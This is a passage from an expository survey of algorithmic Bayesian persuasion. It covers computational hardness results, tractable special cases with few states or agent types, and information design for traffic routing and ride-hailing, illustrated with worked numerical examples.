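| Dughmi | Two agents, zero-sum | Find the best scheme, or act as an FPTAS | Planted clique, with k between log² n and √n |
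| Bhaskar and colleagues | Two agents, zero-sum | Act as an FPTAS | P ≠ NP |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Two agents, zero-sum | Act as a PTAS | Planted clique, with k between log n and √n |
| Rubinstein | Two agents, zero-sum | Act as a PTAS | Exponential time hypothesis |
| Rubinstein | Two agents, zero-sum | Come within a certain constant factor | P ≠ NP |
| Dughmi and Xu | Many agents, no externalities | Come within any constant factor, or act as a PTAS | P ≠ NP |

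P ≠ NP is the weakest of the three assumptions. The other two each imply it, because if P equalled NP, there would be fast algorithms for both 3SAT and planted cliques. Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, so all three remain unproved.

The exponential time hypothesis and the planted clique conjecture could each be false even if P and NP differ. A fast method for finding planted cliques would undermine Dughmi's theorem, but the NP-hardness result of Bhaskar and colleagues would still rule out an FPTAS, and Rubinstein's theorem would still rule out a PTAS if the exponential time hypothesis held. Nobody has derived either assumption from the other. Rubinstein considers the exponential time hypothesis safer because it requires only that some 3SAT problems are hard, while the planted clique conjecture requires typical random graphs to be hard.

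That stronger requirement also makes the planted clique results more informative. An NP-hardness proof shows that every fast algorithm fails on some games, which may be rare and contrived. Dughmi's proof shows that, if the conjecture holds, fast algorithms fail on games built from random graphs with hidden cliques, so the difficulty is not confined to a few exceptional cases.

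## Cases that can be solved quickly: algorithms since 2017

The games behind these hardness results combine many states with many actions or many agents, which makes their public programmes enormous. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that Huiberts reported in November 2026 does not solve this problem, because its running time still grows with the number of variables and constraints, and with thirty agents the public programme has more than a billion possible signals. Faster algorithms have been found for games in which most of these signals can never occur or many are interchangeable.

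### Few states

Haifeng Xu's *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* studies the same setting as Dughmi and Xu, in which each agent chooses whether to act and there are no externalities. Under a posterior p, agent i acts if the expected gain from acting, Σ_θ p(θ) uᵢ(θ), is at least zero.

With two states, good and bad, a posterior is a single number, the probability of the good state. Each agent has at most one threshold at which they switch between acting and not acting. With 30 agents, the thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 31 intervals, and all posteriors inside one interval lead the same agents to act. Ignoring ties, a public signal can therefore produce at most 31 of the 1.07 billion possible sets of acting agents.

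With three states, the posteriors form a triangle. Each agent is indifferent along a straight line across it, and acts on one side of the line but not the other. A new line that crosses k earlier lines adds at most k + 1 cells, so n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 cells. With M states, the number of cells is at most the number of ways to choose M − 1 or fewer of the n agents, which is polynomial in n for fixed M.

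| Number of states | Most cells possible with 30 agents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 466 |
| 5 | 31,931 |
| 10 | about 23 million |
| 31 or more | about 1.07 billion (every set of agents) |

The algorithm also has to find these sets of agents. Xu adds the lines one at a time and keeps a list of cells, each labelled with the agents who act in it. For each cell, two small linear programmes check whether it has points on both sides of the new line. If it does, the cell splits in two; otherwise, only its label is updated for the new agent. With 30 agents and three states, this takes at most 9,050 linear programmes. The public programme then needs only the sets on the list, so it has at most 1,398 unknowns instead of 3.2 billion.

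The principal's goals do not affect the number of cells. The payoff can depend on the set of acting agents in any way, because the algorithm only has to look up its value for the sets on the list. Private recommendations lack this advantage, since the principal can use them to produce any set of agents. Xu cites a proof by Babichenko and Barman that the private problem is hard even to approximate with only two states. In Dughmi and Xu's graph game, however, which has as many states as agents, the private scheme was the easy one to compute.

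The problem can still be intractable when agents are indifferent between acting and not acting. In one of Xu's examples, two states are equally likely, and every agent gains 1 by acting in the first and loses 1 by acting in the second. If the principal reveals nothing, all the agents are indifferent, and the favoured-equilibrium assumption lets the principal choose any set of them to act. The best policy is to reveal nothing and choose the best set, but finding that set may be intractable.

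Xu excludes such cases by requiring the payoff vectors of any M agents to be linearly independent. With three states, this prevents three indifference lines from meeting at one point of the triangle. Where two lines cross, four cells meet, one for each way of breaking the two ties. Three lines through one point would form only six cells, but there are eight ways to break three ties, so the list would miss two sets. Adding a tiny random amount to every payoff meets the requirement with probability 1.

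The method extends to agents with k actions, each of whom contributes a line for every pair of actions. Xu also applies it to a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the seller knows more about the item than the bidders do. Each bidder does best by bidding their expected value for the item, so the ranking of these values determines who wins and whose bid sets the price. The ranking can change only at posteriors where two bidders' values are equal. With three states and a seller who knows the bidders' tastes, these posteriors form one line per pair of bidders. Ten bidders therefore give 45 lines, which create at most 1,036 cells, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings.

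Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, use the same geometry for a single agent who also consults a source the principal cannot see, such as a customer who reads a review site before buying. The agent has two actions and receives one of m private messages. Each message gives the agent a different indifference line, so the agent responds to an announcement as one of m different agents would. The principal does not know the lines and has to learn them by making announcements and watching the agent's choices.

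There may be a huge number of cells, but there are at most m lines, so the principal learns the lines directly. The algorithm moves the posterior along a path from states where the agent prefers one action to states where they prefer the other. In any given state, the probability that the agent takes the first action falls in steps along this path. Each step occurs where the path crosses a line, and its height is the probability of the corresponding private message in that state. Binary search finds the steps in a polynomial number of rounds.

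The principal's total shortfall over T rounds, compared with a principal who knew the private source from the start, grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round halves when T grows sixteenfold. Computing the final scheme from what the principal has learned still takes exponential time.

A small number of states also helps when signals are neither fully public nor fully private. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study a principal who uses several channels, each with its own audience. An agent who follows every channel that another agent follows knows at least as much as that agent. If there is no such pair, the principal can communicate privately with everyone by splitting each agent's message across the channels that agent follows, so that only someone who follows all of them can read it. Seven channels are enough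 for thirty agents if each follows a different set of three, since there are 35 such sets.

Where such pairs exist and form a hierarchy like a chain of command, an algorithm can quickly find a nearly optimal scheme, provided that the number of states is fixed, there are no externalities and the principal's payoff is a sum over agents. For other patterns of channels, Babichenko and colleagues show that finding the best scheme can be NP-hard even when the public and private versions of the problem are both easy.

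### Agents who accept a small loss

With many states, the exact optimum is hard to compute in general, but some of the difficulty comes from requiring exact obedience. In Dughmi and Xu's graph game on a ring of 1,000 vertices, a public signal can persuade at most half of the agents, because two neighbours never both act. Under the prior, however, each agent expects to lose only about 0.00175 by acting, since most states barely affect them. If agents tolerated a loss of 0.002, they would all act without a signal.

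Bi-criteria approximations let agents lose up to ε by following a recommendation. Xu gives a polynomial-time scheme of this kind, for any fixed ε, when the principal's payoff does not depend on the state and is submodular. A payoff is submodular if an extra agent who acts adds no more to it when many others already act than when few do. Examples are the number of agents who act and a payoff of 1 if at least one agent acts.

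Like Cheng and colleagues, Xu replaces each posterior with a random sample of states. The sample has 2 ln(2/ε)/ε² draws, about 600 when ε is 0.1, however many agents there are. A sample of this size is rarely misleading for any one agent, but with thousands of agents it will be misleading for some, so the scheme works only if losing a few agents has little effect on the principal's payoff.

Suppose a set of agents would act under the true posterior, and each drops out with probability at most ε after the sampling. Xu proves that if the payoff is submodular and never falls when more agents act, the principal keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of it on average. The worst case for such a payoff is that all the agents drop out together, and the full set still acts with probability at least 1 − ε. The bound can fail for a principal who needs every agent to act, because if thirty agents each drop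 out 1% of the time, and never two at once, someone is missing 30% of the time.

For each posterior that a sample can produce, Xu's algorithm lets every agent with an expected gain of at least −ε act. A linear programme then chooses how often each posterior should occur. If the payoff can fall when more agents act, the guarantee drops to about half of the best payoff. Like Cheng and colleagues' algorithms, the algorithm is impractical when there are many states.

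The agents' tolerance for loss cannot shrink much as their number n grows if the problem is to stay tractable. Xu proves that if they accept a loss of at most 1/(4n), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP. For private recommendations, the bi-criteria approximation is itself NP-hard, even with only two states.

Xu also considers users of an app who either follow all of its recommendations or delete it and act on the prior. Each agent then has a single constraint, that following the app must be at least as good on average as doing without it. What the agent learns from any one announcement no longer matters, so public signals can achieve whatever private ones can. On the ring of five vertices, this raises the share of agents that a public scheme can persuade from 40% to 68%, which is what private signals achieve under exact obedience.

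For this kind of obedience, the best scheme can be computed quickly if and only if there is a fast way to find the set of agents that maximises the principal's payoff minus a given weight for each agent in the set. Dughmi and Xu had found a similar equivalence for private recommendations, but only for principals who always prefer more agents to act.

### Arbitrary goals, and a lower bound that lost its assumption

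Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, removed the restriction to submodular payoffs. Agents can have any number of actions but still don't affect one another's payoffs, and the principal's payoff can depend on the state. That payoff may now fall sharply if even one agent doesn't act as intended, so the sample has to be accurate for every agent at once. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. For thirty agents with two actions and a margin of 0.1 on both criteria, the formula in the proof gives about 25,000 draws.

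The resulting algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. It brings the principal's payoff as close as desired to the optimum, provided that the principal can quickly find the best combination of actions from those each agent is nearly willing to take.

Castiglioni and colleagues then argued that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every payoff. In their proof, the principal gets 1 if at least k voters choose a certain candidate and 0 otherwise. A voter supports the candidate if a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities is at least zero. The principal must therefore find probabilities that satisfy at least k of many linear inequalities, one for each voter.

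The proof turns a 3SAT formula into such a list. To win, the candidate needs several large blocks of voters, who support the candidate only if the posterior is spread evenly over the parts of the formula. The candidate also needs a few more votes, which are available only if the posterior encodes consistent truth values. If the formula has a solution, some scheme makes the candidate win with certainty; otherwise, the candidate cannot win under any posterior, even if the voters accept a small loss. An algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best payoff would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

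The size of the election is exponential in roughly √n, where n is the size of the formula, as in Rubinstein's proof for zero-sum games. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the problem therefore requires quasi-polynomial time, which almost exactly matches the algorithm's running time.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The proof gives an algorithm that solves 3SAT with n variables in about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n) steps, which is slightly less than exponential. As originally stated, Castiglioni and colleagues' lower bound and Rubinstein's theorem that zero-sum signalling has no PTAS no longer follow from a credible assumption. Both may still be true, since Computational Complexity points out that a false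 hypothesis can have true consequences.

In this case, we can replace it with the weaker assumption that nobody can solve 3SAT much faster than the new algorithm does. The construction is still valid, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these elections would solve 3SAT in about 2^(√n) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. That would be far faster than the new algorithm, whose exponent is smaller than n only by a factor of about √(log n). The lower bound already ignores factors of this size, so under the weaker assumption, solving these elections still takes quasi-polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to Rubinstein's game.

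The theorems that assume the planted clique conjecture or P ≠ NP do not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm does not solve other NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, any faster, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables.

### Few types of agent

Xu's cells and both sampling schemes require that there are no externalities between agents. Otherwise, an agent's indifference line depends on what the others do. With thirty agents and two actions each, every agent could have a separate line for each of about 537 million combinations of the others' actions.

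In *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025) allow externalities but assume that the agents fall into a small number of types. Agents of the same type have the same payoff function. Everyone's payoff, including the principal's, depends on the others only through how many agents of each type take each action.

Thirty agents with two actions have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 action profiles. If the agents are identical, only the number choosing each action matters, which leaves 31 possible counts. With two types of fifteen agents each, there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of counts. Thirty identical agents with three actions have 496 combinations, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ action profiles.

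For each count, the principal can decide in advance which agents will act, because swapping two agents of the same type affects neither the persuasion constraints nor the principal's payoff. Suppose that all the agents are alike. Let φ(θ, m) be the probability of recommending in state θ that m particular agents act. Write A(m, θ) for the payoff of an agent who acts when m agents act in total, and N(m, θ) for the payoff of an agent who does not. The persuasion constraints for each m are

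Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(θ, m) [A(m, θ) − N(m − 1, θ)] ≥ 0

Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(θ, m) [N(m, θ) − A(m + 1, θ)] ≥ 0.

Each agent has two persuasion constraints. The first ensures that an agent who acts does not gain by stopping, and the second that an agent who does not act does not gain by starting. With thirty agents and three states, the programme has 93 unknowns and 60 persuasion constraints.

Identical agents were an obstacle to the cell argument because they are all indifferent at the same posteriors and the principal may care which of them act. Here the principal cares only about how many act, so identical agents are no longer an obstacle.

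In one of Shaki and colleagues' examples, a drug company wants a committee to accept its drug, which is safe with probability 1/4. The committee has two senior members with two votes each and three junior members with one vote each, and acceptance takes four of the seven votes. The company gets 2 if the committee accepts a safe drug and 1 if it accepts an unsafe one. Everyone gets 0 if the committee rejects the drug. The table gives the members' payoffs if it accepts.

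| | Drug is unsafe | Drug is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Senior member who voted to accept | −3 | 1 |
| Senior member who voted to reject | −2 | −1 |
| Junior member who voted to accept | −3 | 1 |
| Junior member who voted to reject | 2 | −2 |

The committee has 32 voting patterns but only 3 × 4 = 12 counts of senior and junior votes to accept. If all five members vote to accept, no single member can change the result, so each compares the two votes given that the drug will pass. Voting to accept is better for a senior member if the probability that the drug is safe is at least 1/3, and for a junior member if it is at least 5/8. No other pattern leads to acceptance at a lower probability, because the pivotal members would prefer to stop the drug.

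The company's best scheme therefore produces a posterior of 5/8 as often as possible, which is 40% of the time. It recommends acceptance for every safe drug and for one in five unsafe ones. The company's expected payoff is 0.4 × (2 × 5/8 + 1 × 3/8) = 0.65, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure.

### When groups can deviate together

The company's scheme can fail if members coordinate. At a posterior of 5/8, a member who votes to accept expects a payoff of 5/8 − 3 × 3/8 = −1/2 when the drug passes. If the two senior members both switch their votes, the committee rejects the drug and they each get 0. Shaki and colleagues call a signal stable if no group of at most d agents can switch actions and all become strictly better off. The ordinary persuasion constraint is the case d = 1. With d = 2, the committee accepts the drug only if the posterior is at least 3/4. The company can produce that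 posterior a third of the time, and its expected payoff falls to about 0.58.

Once groups can deviate, plain recommendations may not be enough. Shaki and colleagues show this with two identical agents, two equally likely states and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The principal wants both agents to take a₁, which gives each a payoff of, say, 1. If one agent takes a₂ and the other a₃, a₂ yields 0 and a₃ yields 10 in the first state, and these payoffs are swapped in the second. Every other combination gives both agents −1.

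Suppose the principal always recommends a₁ to both agents and reveals nothing else. Neither agent would deviate alone, because that leads to a payoff of −1. But they could switch together to a₂ and a₃, where each expects (0 + 10)/2 = 5. If the principal also reveals the state, the agent who would get 0 refuses to switch, and both stay with a₁. The recommended actions are the same in both cases, so the agents must stay because of the extra information.

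The usual argument for merging signals, which averages each agent's gains from complying, does not work here. A group deviation fails if at least one member does not gain from it, and that member may differ from one signal to another. In the example, the agent who would take a₂ refuses in the first state and the agent who would take a₃ refuses in the second, but neither has a reason to refuse after a merged signal.

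Shaki and colleagues attach a blocking profile to each recommendation. For every joint deviation, the profile lists which agents would not gain, identified by type, recommended action and the action they would switch to. The principal can merge two signals with the same counts and blocking profile, because the same inequalities hold after either signal. The programme then has one unknown for each combination of state, count and blocking profile, and a linear constraint for each entry in a profile.

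In the example, the principal needs two signals, both recommending a₁. The first also shows that the agent who would take a₂ in a joint switch would not gain from it, and the second shows the same for a₃. Neither has to reveal the state completely. Under the first signal, the agent who would take a₂ must expect at most 1 from switching, which requires the first state to have a probability of at least 0.9.

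The programme has polynomial size if the maximum group size d, the number of types and the number of actions are fixed, but it grows very quickly with d. For identical agents with two actions, a deviation in which some agents start acting and others stop can fail because of those who would start, those who would stop, or both. When d = 2, there is only one such deviation, so there are at most three blocking profiles for each count. There can be 59,049 when d = 5 and about 3 × 10²¹ when d = 10. Shaki and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when d can grow with the game, whether the signals are public or private.

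With private recommendations, the mediator must also keep agents unsure of one another's roles. Suppose the mediator in chicken always picks the first driver when it wants only one to swerve. A second driver who is told to swerve then knows that the first will swerve too, and goes straight. The mediator can therefore never get both to swerve, and the drivers' total payoff is 9. Shaki and colleagues have the principal first choose a pattern of roles and then randomly assign agents of the same type to those roles. This way, the mediator can again reach the total of 10.5.

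The leading application is a navigation app, where a user's type is an origin-destination pair and the actions are routes. The polynomial guarantee does not cover large road networks, because they have many types and many routes.

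## Traffic and other congested resources, 2015 to now

Drivers on a busy road slow one another down, so they usually do better as a group if they spread out over several routes. But each driver ignores the delay they cause to others, so too many take whichever route looks fastest. A navigation service that knows about accidents and road works can try to reduce total travel time by choosing what to tell drivers. The principal in these models minimises total cost, which is the same as maximising social welfare.

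Most of the models treat traffic as a flow of so many drivers that no single one affects travel times. The flow is in Wardrop equilibrium when no driver could arrive sooner by another route. If every road slows down as traffic grows, each public signal leads to exactly one equilibrium flow, so the results for public signals hold without the favoured-equilibrium assumption.

### Two routes

Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2017), in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, give a simple example in which drivers choose between a highway and a back road. The highway takes no time if it is clear and 1 hour if there are road works, however many drivers use it. The two states are equally likely. The back road takes 1/3 + 2s hours, where s is the share of drivers on it.

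Suppose that after a public signal, drivers believe there are road works with probability p, so they expect the highway to take p hours. If p is at most 1/3, everyone takes the highway. If p is higher, drivers move to the back road until it is as slow as the highway. Either way, the average trip takes p hours. The posteriors average to the prior, which is 1/2, so the average trip takes half an hour under every public scheme. With no signal, 1/12 of the drivers take the back road in both states, while with full disclosure 1/3 take it when there are road works and none do otherwise.

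A planner who could assign routes would send only 1/6 of the drivers to the back road during road works. Drivers who leave the highway do not speed it up, but they slow down everyone on the back road. The average travel time is then 17/36, or about 0.472.

Private recommendations achieve the same result. When there are road works, the principal tells each driver, with probability 1/6, to take the back road, and tells the rest to take the highway. When there are none, it sends everyone to the highway. A driver who hears "highway" puts the probability of road works at 5/11, and so expects to spend 0.45 hours on the highway or 0.48 on the back road. A driver who hears "back road" knows that there are road works and saves 20 minutes by complying.

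Public schemes do not always lead to the same average travel time, though full disclosure and silence do in an example from *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022). The example has two roads and two equally likely states. In state A, the first road takes 1 hour and the second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using that road. In state B, the first road takes x hours and the second takes 2. Under full disclosure, all drivers take the second road in state A and the first in state B, and every trip takes an hour. Under silence, everyone takes the first road, and trips again average an hour.

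The principal can do better by announcing "A" in state A and sometimes also in state B. The remaining doubt keeps some drivers on the first road, and in state A a planner would want half the drivers there. The best probability of announcing "A" in state B is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which brings the cost down to about 0.914. Griesbach and colleagues give the best probability as 1/4, but the cost is then 0.925.

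Full disclosure can also be the worst policy. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) describes two identical roads that each take x hours when clear, where x is the share of drivers on the road, and 1 hour after an accident. If only one road has had an accident and drivers know which, they all take the other, which then also takes an hour. If they know nothing, half of them take each road, which is the split a planner would choose in every state. The table gives the average travel time in hours, and its last column assumes an accident probability of 1/2 on each road.

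| Policy | Road works | Changing sensitivity | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Full disclosure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Best public scheme | 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.75 |
| Best private scheme | 0.472 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

In all three examples, the best private scheme does as well as a planner who assigns routes. It can improve on public signals only because drivers are unsure of the state. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) studied a class of games that includes routing with delays that grow with traffic. They showed that when the state is known, correlated recommendations can only produce random mixtures of Wardrop equilibria, so a mediator like the one in the game of chicken would not help these drivers. They also showed that when the state is unknown, the principal can "fully implement" any Bayes correlated equilibrium, meaning that it can design signals under which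 the drivers have no other equilibrium.

### The 4/3 bound

Bhaskar and colleagues proved that if each road's travel time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic, then total travel time under full disclosure is at most 4/3 of that under the best public scheme, on any network. The proof relies on the price of anarchy, which is the largest possible ratio of total travel time in equilibrium to the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning routes. Roughgarden and Tardos had shown that this ratio is 4/3 for delays of this form. Two roads are enough to reach it. Suppose one road always takes an hour and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it. In equilibrium all drivers choose the second road and spend an hour, but a planner would put half on each, for an average of 3/4 of an hour.

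The rest of the proof is short:

1. After any signal, drivers settle on one flow, and the cost of that signal is the flow's average cost over the states that may have led to it.
2. In each state, this flow costs at least as much as the planner's best flow for that state.
3. The planner's best flow costs at least 3/4 as much as the equilibrium in which drivers know the state.
4. Averaging over signals and states, any scheme costs at least 3/4 as much as full disclosure.

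The same argument covers private signals, because no message can produce a better flow than the planner's. There is no such guarantee if drivers are told nothing. For example, if one of two roads is clear, the other takes 100 hours, and drivers cannot tell which is which, they lose 50 hours on average. Full disclosure would eliminate this delay.

Bhaskar and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 4/3, even if all drivers share one origin and one destination. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than telling drivers everything.

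The proof uses Braess's paradox, in which closing a road makes every trip faster. Finding which roads to close was already known to be NP-hard, even to within a factor slightly below 4/3 of the best possible result. A principal can effectively close a road by making drivers suspect that it is very slow. In the game that Bhaskar and colleagues construct, drivers choose between two copies of the same network, and one road somewhere has an enormous delay. The best scheme uses two signals. The first makes drivers suspect the entrance to the second copy and the roads in the first copy that are better closed. Beliefs must average to the prior, so the second signal makes drivers suspect the good roads of the first copy, which does no harm because everyone is then using the second copy. A scheme close enough to the best one would therefore reveal which roads to close.

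### Networks where drivers should know everything

This construction needs a complicated network and a separate state for every road. Griesbach and colleagues looked for networks on which the problem is easy. They assume that the state affects only the fixed part of each road's travel time, not how quickly the road slows down with traffic. If all drivers share an origin and a destination, full public disclosure is optimal for every set of delays exactly when the network is series-parallel, meaning that one can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side.

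The proof uses the equilibrium cost as a function of the posterior. This cost is linear in the posterior as long as the same roads remain in use. On a series-parallel network, the cost at every posterior equals the lowest of the linear functions for the different sets of roads, so its graph is concave and full disclosure is optimal for a principal who minimises cost. The highway and the back road are a borderline case because their graph is a straight line.

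Every other network contains the shape from Braess's paradox. Two routes each consist of a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it and a road that always takes 1 hour, in opposite orders, and a bridge joins their midpoints. A driver who crosses the bridge uses both roads that slow down with traffic. Suppose the bridge takes either 0 hours or 1 hour, with equal probability. If drivers know that it takes no time, they all cross it and need 2 hours. If they know that it takes an hour, they split evenly between the two outer routes and need 1.5 hours. The average travel time under full disclosure is therefore 1.75 hours.

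If the principal says nothing, drivers expect the bridge to take half an hour. When half of them take each outer route, the route over the bridge would also take 1.5 hours on average, so nobody gains by switching. Drivers therefore avoid the bridge and take 1.5 hours in both states. If they believe that the bridge is slow with probability p, their expected travel time is 2 − p hours when p is below 1/2 and 1.5 hours otherwise. This function is convex, so silence is optimal whatever the prior.

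Full disclosure can be suboptimal even on a series-parallel network if the other assumptions fail. The examples with accidents and with changing sensitivity have only two parallel roads, but the state alters how the roads respond to traffic, and full disclosure is not optimal. Griesbach and colleagues also give an example with two parallel roads in which half of the drivers can use only the first. The travel cost there is 1 under full disclosure, compared with 7/8 when nothing is disclosed.

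For general networks, fixing in advance which roads drivers use after each signal reduces the problem to a linear programme. The equilibrium conditions are then linear in the flow and the posterior. Like the persuasion constraints, they stay linear when multiplied by the probability of the signal, with flow times probability as the unknown. Choosing the right sets of roads remains difficult. Some networks have exponentially many candidates even with two states, but with m parallel roads, two states and a single group of drivers, the number grows no faster than m³.

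Real networks may have few candidate sets. Griesbach and colleagues ran simulations on a simplified road map of Sioux Falls with 24 junctions and 76 links, a standard test case in transport research. They used two states, which differed in the free-flow travel times of between 5% and 100% of the links. They tested four such shares, with 50 random instances of each, and the number of different candidate sets was at most in the low two digits. In one instance that they plot, the cost curve appears concave, so full disclosure is best. In another, with twice the demand, different endpoints and a different way of drawing the delays, silence was better for some priors. The states were invented, so the results are better evidence about computing time than about how often real drivers would benefit from silence.

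### When each driver counts

With few drivers, each one affects the others' travel times, and there may again be several equilibria. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, study agents who each choose a single resource, such as a road, a machine or a neighbourhood to search for passengers.

In their example, two drivers choose among three roads. One of the first two roads, picked at random, is blocked and costs 2. The other is free for a lone driver but costs each driver 1 if both use it. The third road always costs slightly less than 1.2. With full disclosure, both drivers take the open road, for a total cost of 2. With no disclosure, each driver takes a different one of the first two roads, and the total is again 2.

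The best public scheme names the open road correctly 80% of the time. The second driver would face an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 by joining the first driver there, and so prefers the third road. The total cost falls to about 1.6. With private signals, the principal can tell one driver which road is open and tell the other nothing. The uninformed driver takes the third road, because either of the other two would cost 1.5 on average, and the total cost is about 1.2.

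Zhou and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for both the best public and the best private scheme when the number of resources is fixed. The number of agents can be arbitrary, costs can be any increasing functions, and some agents may be unable to use some resources. For public signals, they use the dual, which has one price per state and requires finding the best posterior at given prices. They classify equilibria by how many agents use each resource and by whether someone at each resource would like to move to each of the others. Thirty agents and three resources give at most 496 × 64 = 31,744 classes. Solving one small linear programme per class finds the best posterior.

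The algorithm for public signals relies on the favoured-equilibrium assumption. When there are many resources, Zhou and colleagues prove that finding an FPTAS for public signals is NP-hard, whichever equilibria the agents play. They left open whether the best private scheme is also hard to find, and whether the best correlated equilibrium of these games can be found quickly even with a single state.

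Drivers who decide once whether to follow an app, like the users in Xu's model, are easier to handle. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) studies private recommendations to such drivers on general road networks. In its example, three researchers drive from an airport to a conference. When the fast road is clear, the app sends all three along it. During road works, it sends one of them, chosen at random, along the fast road and the other two along the alternative. Each is willing to commit because following the app is better on average than always taking either road.

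Castiglioni and colleagues show that the best scheme of this kind can be computed in polynomial time if all drivers share an origin and a destination and delays are linear. As in Dughmi and Xu's private programme, the dual reduces the problem to a search, here for the best combination of routes at given prices. Because the drivers are interchangeable, this search depends only on how many use each road, and standard minimum-cost flow methods can solve it. If drivers can have different sets of routes, the problem is NP-hard, even when there is no hidden state and each driver uses a single road.

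### Going where the customers are

When a concert ends, a ride-hailing company could tell every nearby driver that there will be customers, but too many might come. *Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (Yang, Iyer and Frazier, 2019) models this with N agents who each decide whether to move to a place that may have a resource. If it does, each of the n agents who move gets F(n), which falls as n grows. Moving reduces agent i's payoff by r(i), and staying yields 0.

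For example, two drivers each have a moving cost of 0.5, and customers are present with probability 0.8. If there are customers, a driver who goes alone earns 1, and two drivers who both go earn 0.6 each.

| Policy | What happens | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Both go whenever there are customers | 0.16 |
| No disclosure | One goes, whether or not there are customers | 0.30 |
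| Best public scheme | One goes, except in a fifth of the cases without customers | 0.32 |
| Best private scheme | One goes, chosen at random, only if there are customers | 0.40 |

The public scheme cannot reveal for certain that there are customers, because both drivers would then go. It has to keep the posterior probability of customers at or below 5/6, the level above which a second driver would join the first. Under the private scheme, a driver who is told to stay cannot tell whether there are no customers or the other driver has gone. Going would yield (2/3) × 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so the driver stays.

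For 20 agents, the full private programme would cover about a million possible sets of movers. Yang and colleagues reduce it to N² variables. They first show that the principal should never send anyone when there is no resource. Let pᵢₖ be the probability, when there is one, that exactly k agents are told to move and i is among them. An agent's payoff depends only on how many others move, so agent i follows a recommendation to move if

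Σₖ pᵢₖ [F(k) − r(i)] ≥ 0.

The constraint for staying is linear in the same variables. Adding pⱼₖ over all agents j counts each event with k movers once per mover, so dividing the sum by k gives the probability that k agents move. Subtracting pᵢₖ leaves the probability that k agents move and agent i stays. For 20 agents, the new programme has 400 variables.

The principal must still turn these probabilities into a set of agents. It first draws the number k, then removes agents one at a time, with probabilities chosen so that each agent remains in the set with the required probability. If two of three agents should move, with individual probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the principal leaves out the first agent with probability 0.1, the second with 0.4 and the third with 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that such a draw exists whenever the probabilities sum to k and none is above 1, so the smaller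 programme has the same optimum as the larger one.

The public programme is even smaller. A public signal may lead to several equilibria, including some in which agents with high moving costs move while those with low costs stay. Yang and colleagues show that in the best equilibrium the agents with the lowest costs always move and no agent randomises. A signal therefore only has to specify how many agents should move, which leaves 2(N + 1) variables, or 42 for 20 agents. The best public scheme uses at most two signals.

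In numerical comparisons with 20 agents, a resource present 80% of the time, and a range of payoff and cost functions, private signals came close to the highest possible welfare in most cases. The best public scheme usually did better than both no disclosure and full disclosure. The advantage of private over public signals was largest when agents had similar moving costs. When costs differ, a public signal can attract some agents while those with high costs stay away, but identical agents all have the same reason to go.

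### Why a planner might still speak publicly

Public signals cannot send similar drivers different ways, but doing so sometimes helps little. Vasserman and colleagues compared private recommendations with the planner's optimum on parallel roads with linear delays, where drivers know what kinds of road there are but not which is which. With m roads, total travel time under the best recommendations is at most 4m/(3m + 1) times the optimum. This bound is 8/7 for two roads and approaches 4/3 as m grows.

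In the worst case with two roads, one takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and the other always takes half an hour. The planner would put a quarter of the drivers on the first road, for an average travel time of 7/16 of an hour. Most drivers would then be on the slower road, so anyone told to take a particular road would expect to do better on the other one. The only recommendations that drivers will follow split them evenly, which gives an average of half an hour, the same as full disclosure. Das and colleagues found a partial gain in a version of Braess's network where the state changes how quickly roads slow down. The average travel time in that network is 2 under any public signal, about 1.90 under the best private recommendations, and about 1.69 at the planner's optimum.

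Private recommendations also fail if drivers share them. In the highway example, a driver who was sent to the highway and learns that someone else was sent to the back road knows there are road works, and would save 20 minutes by switching. Passengers could learn the same thing by checking their own phones. Das and colleagues consider this a small problem, because most travel in the United States is by people driving alone and an app could use GPS to give everyone in a car the same advice. Yang and colleagues take leaks more seriously and cite them as one reason to study public signals.

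Their other reason is fairness, since a public body may not want to appear to tell people conflicting things. In the highway example, no driver does worse in either state under private advice than under full disclosure. During road works, drivers on the highway still need an hour and those on the back road need 40 minutes. But in Das and colleagues' version of Braess's network, some drivers do worse than under full disclosure.

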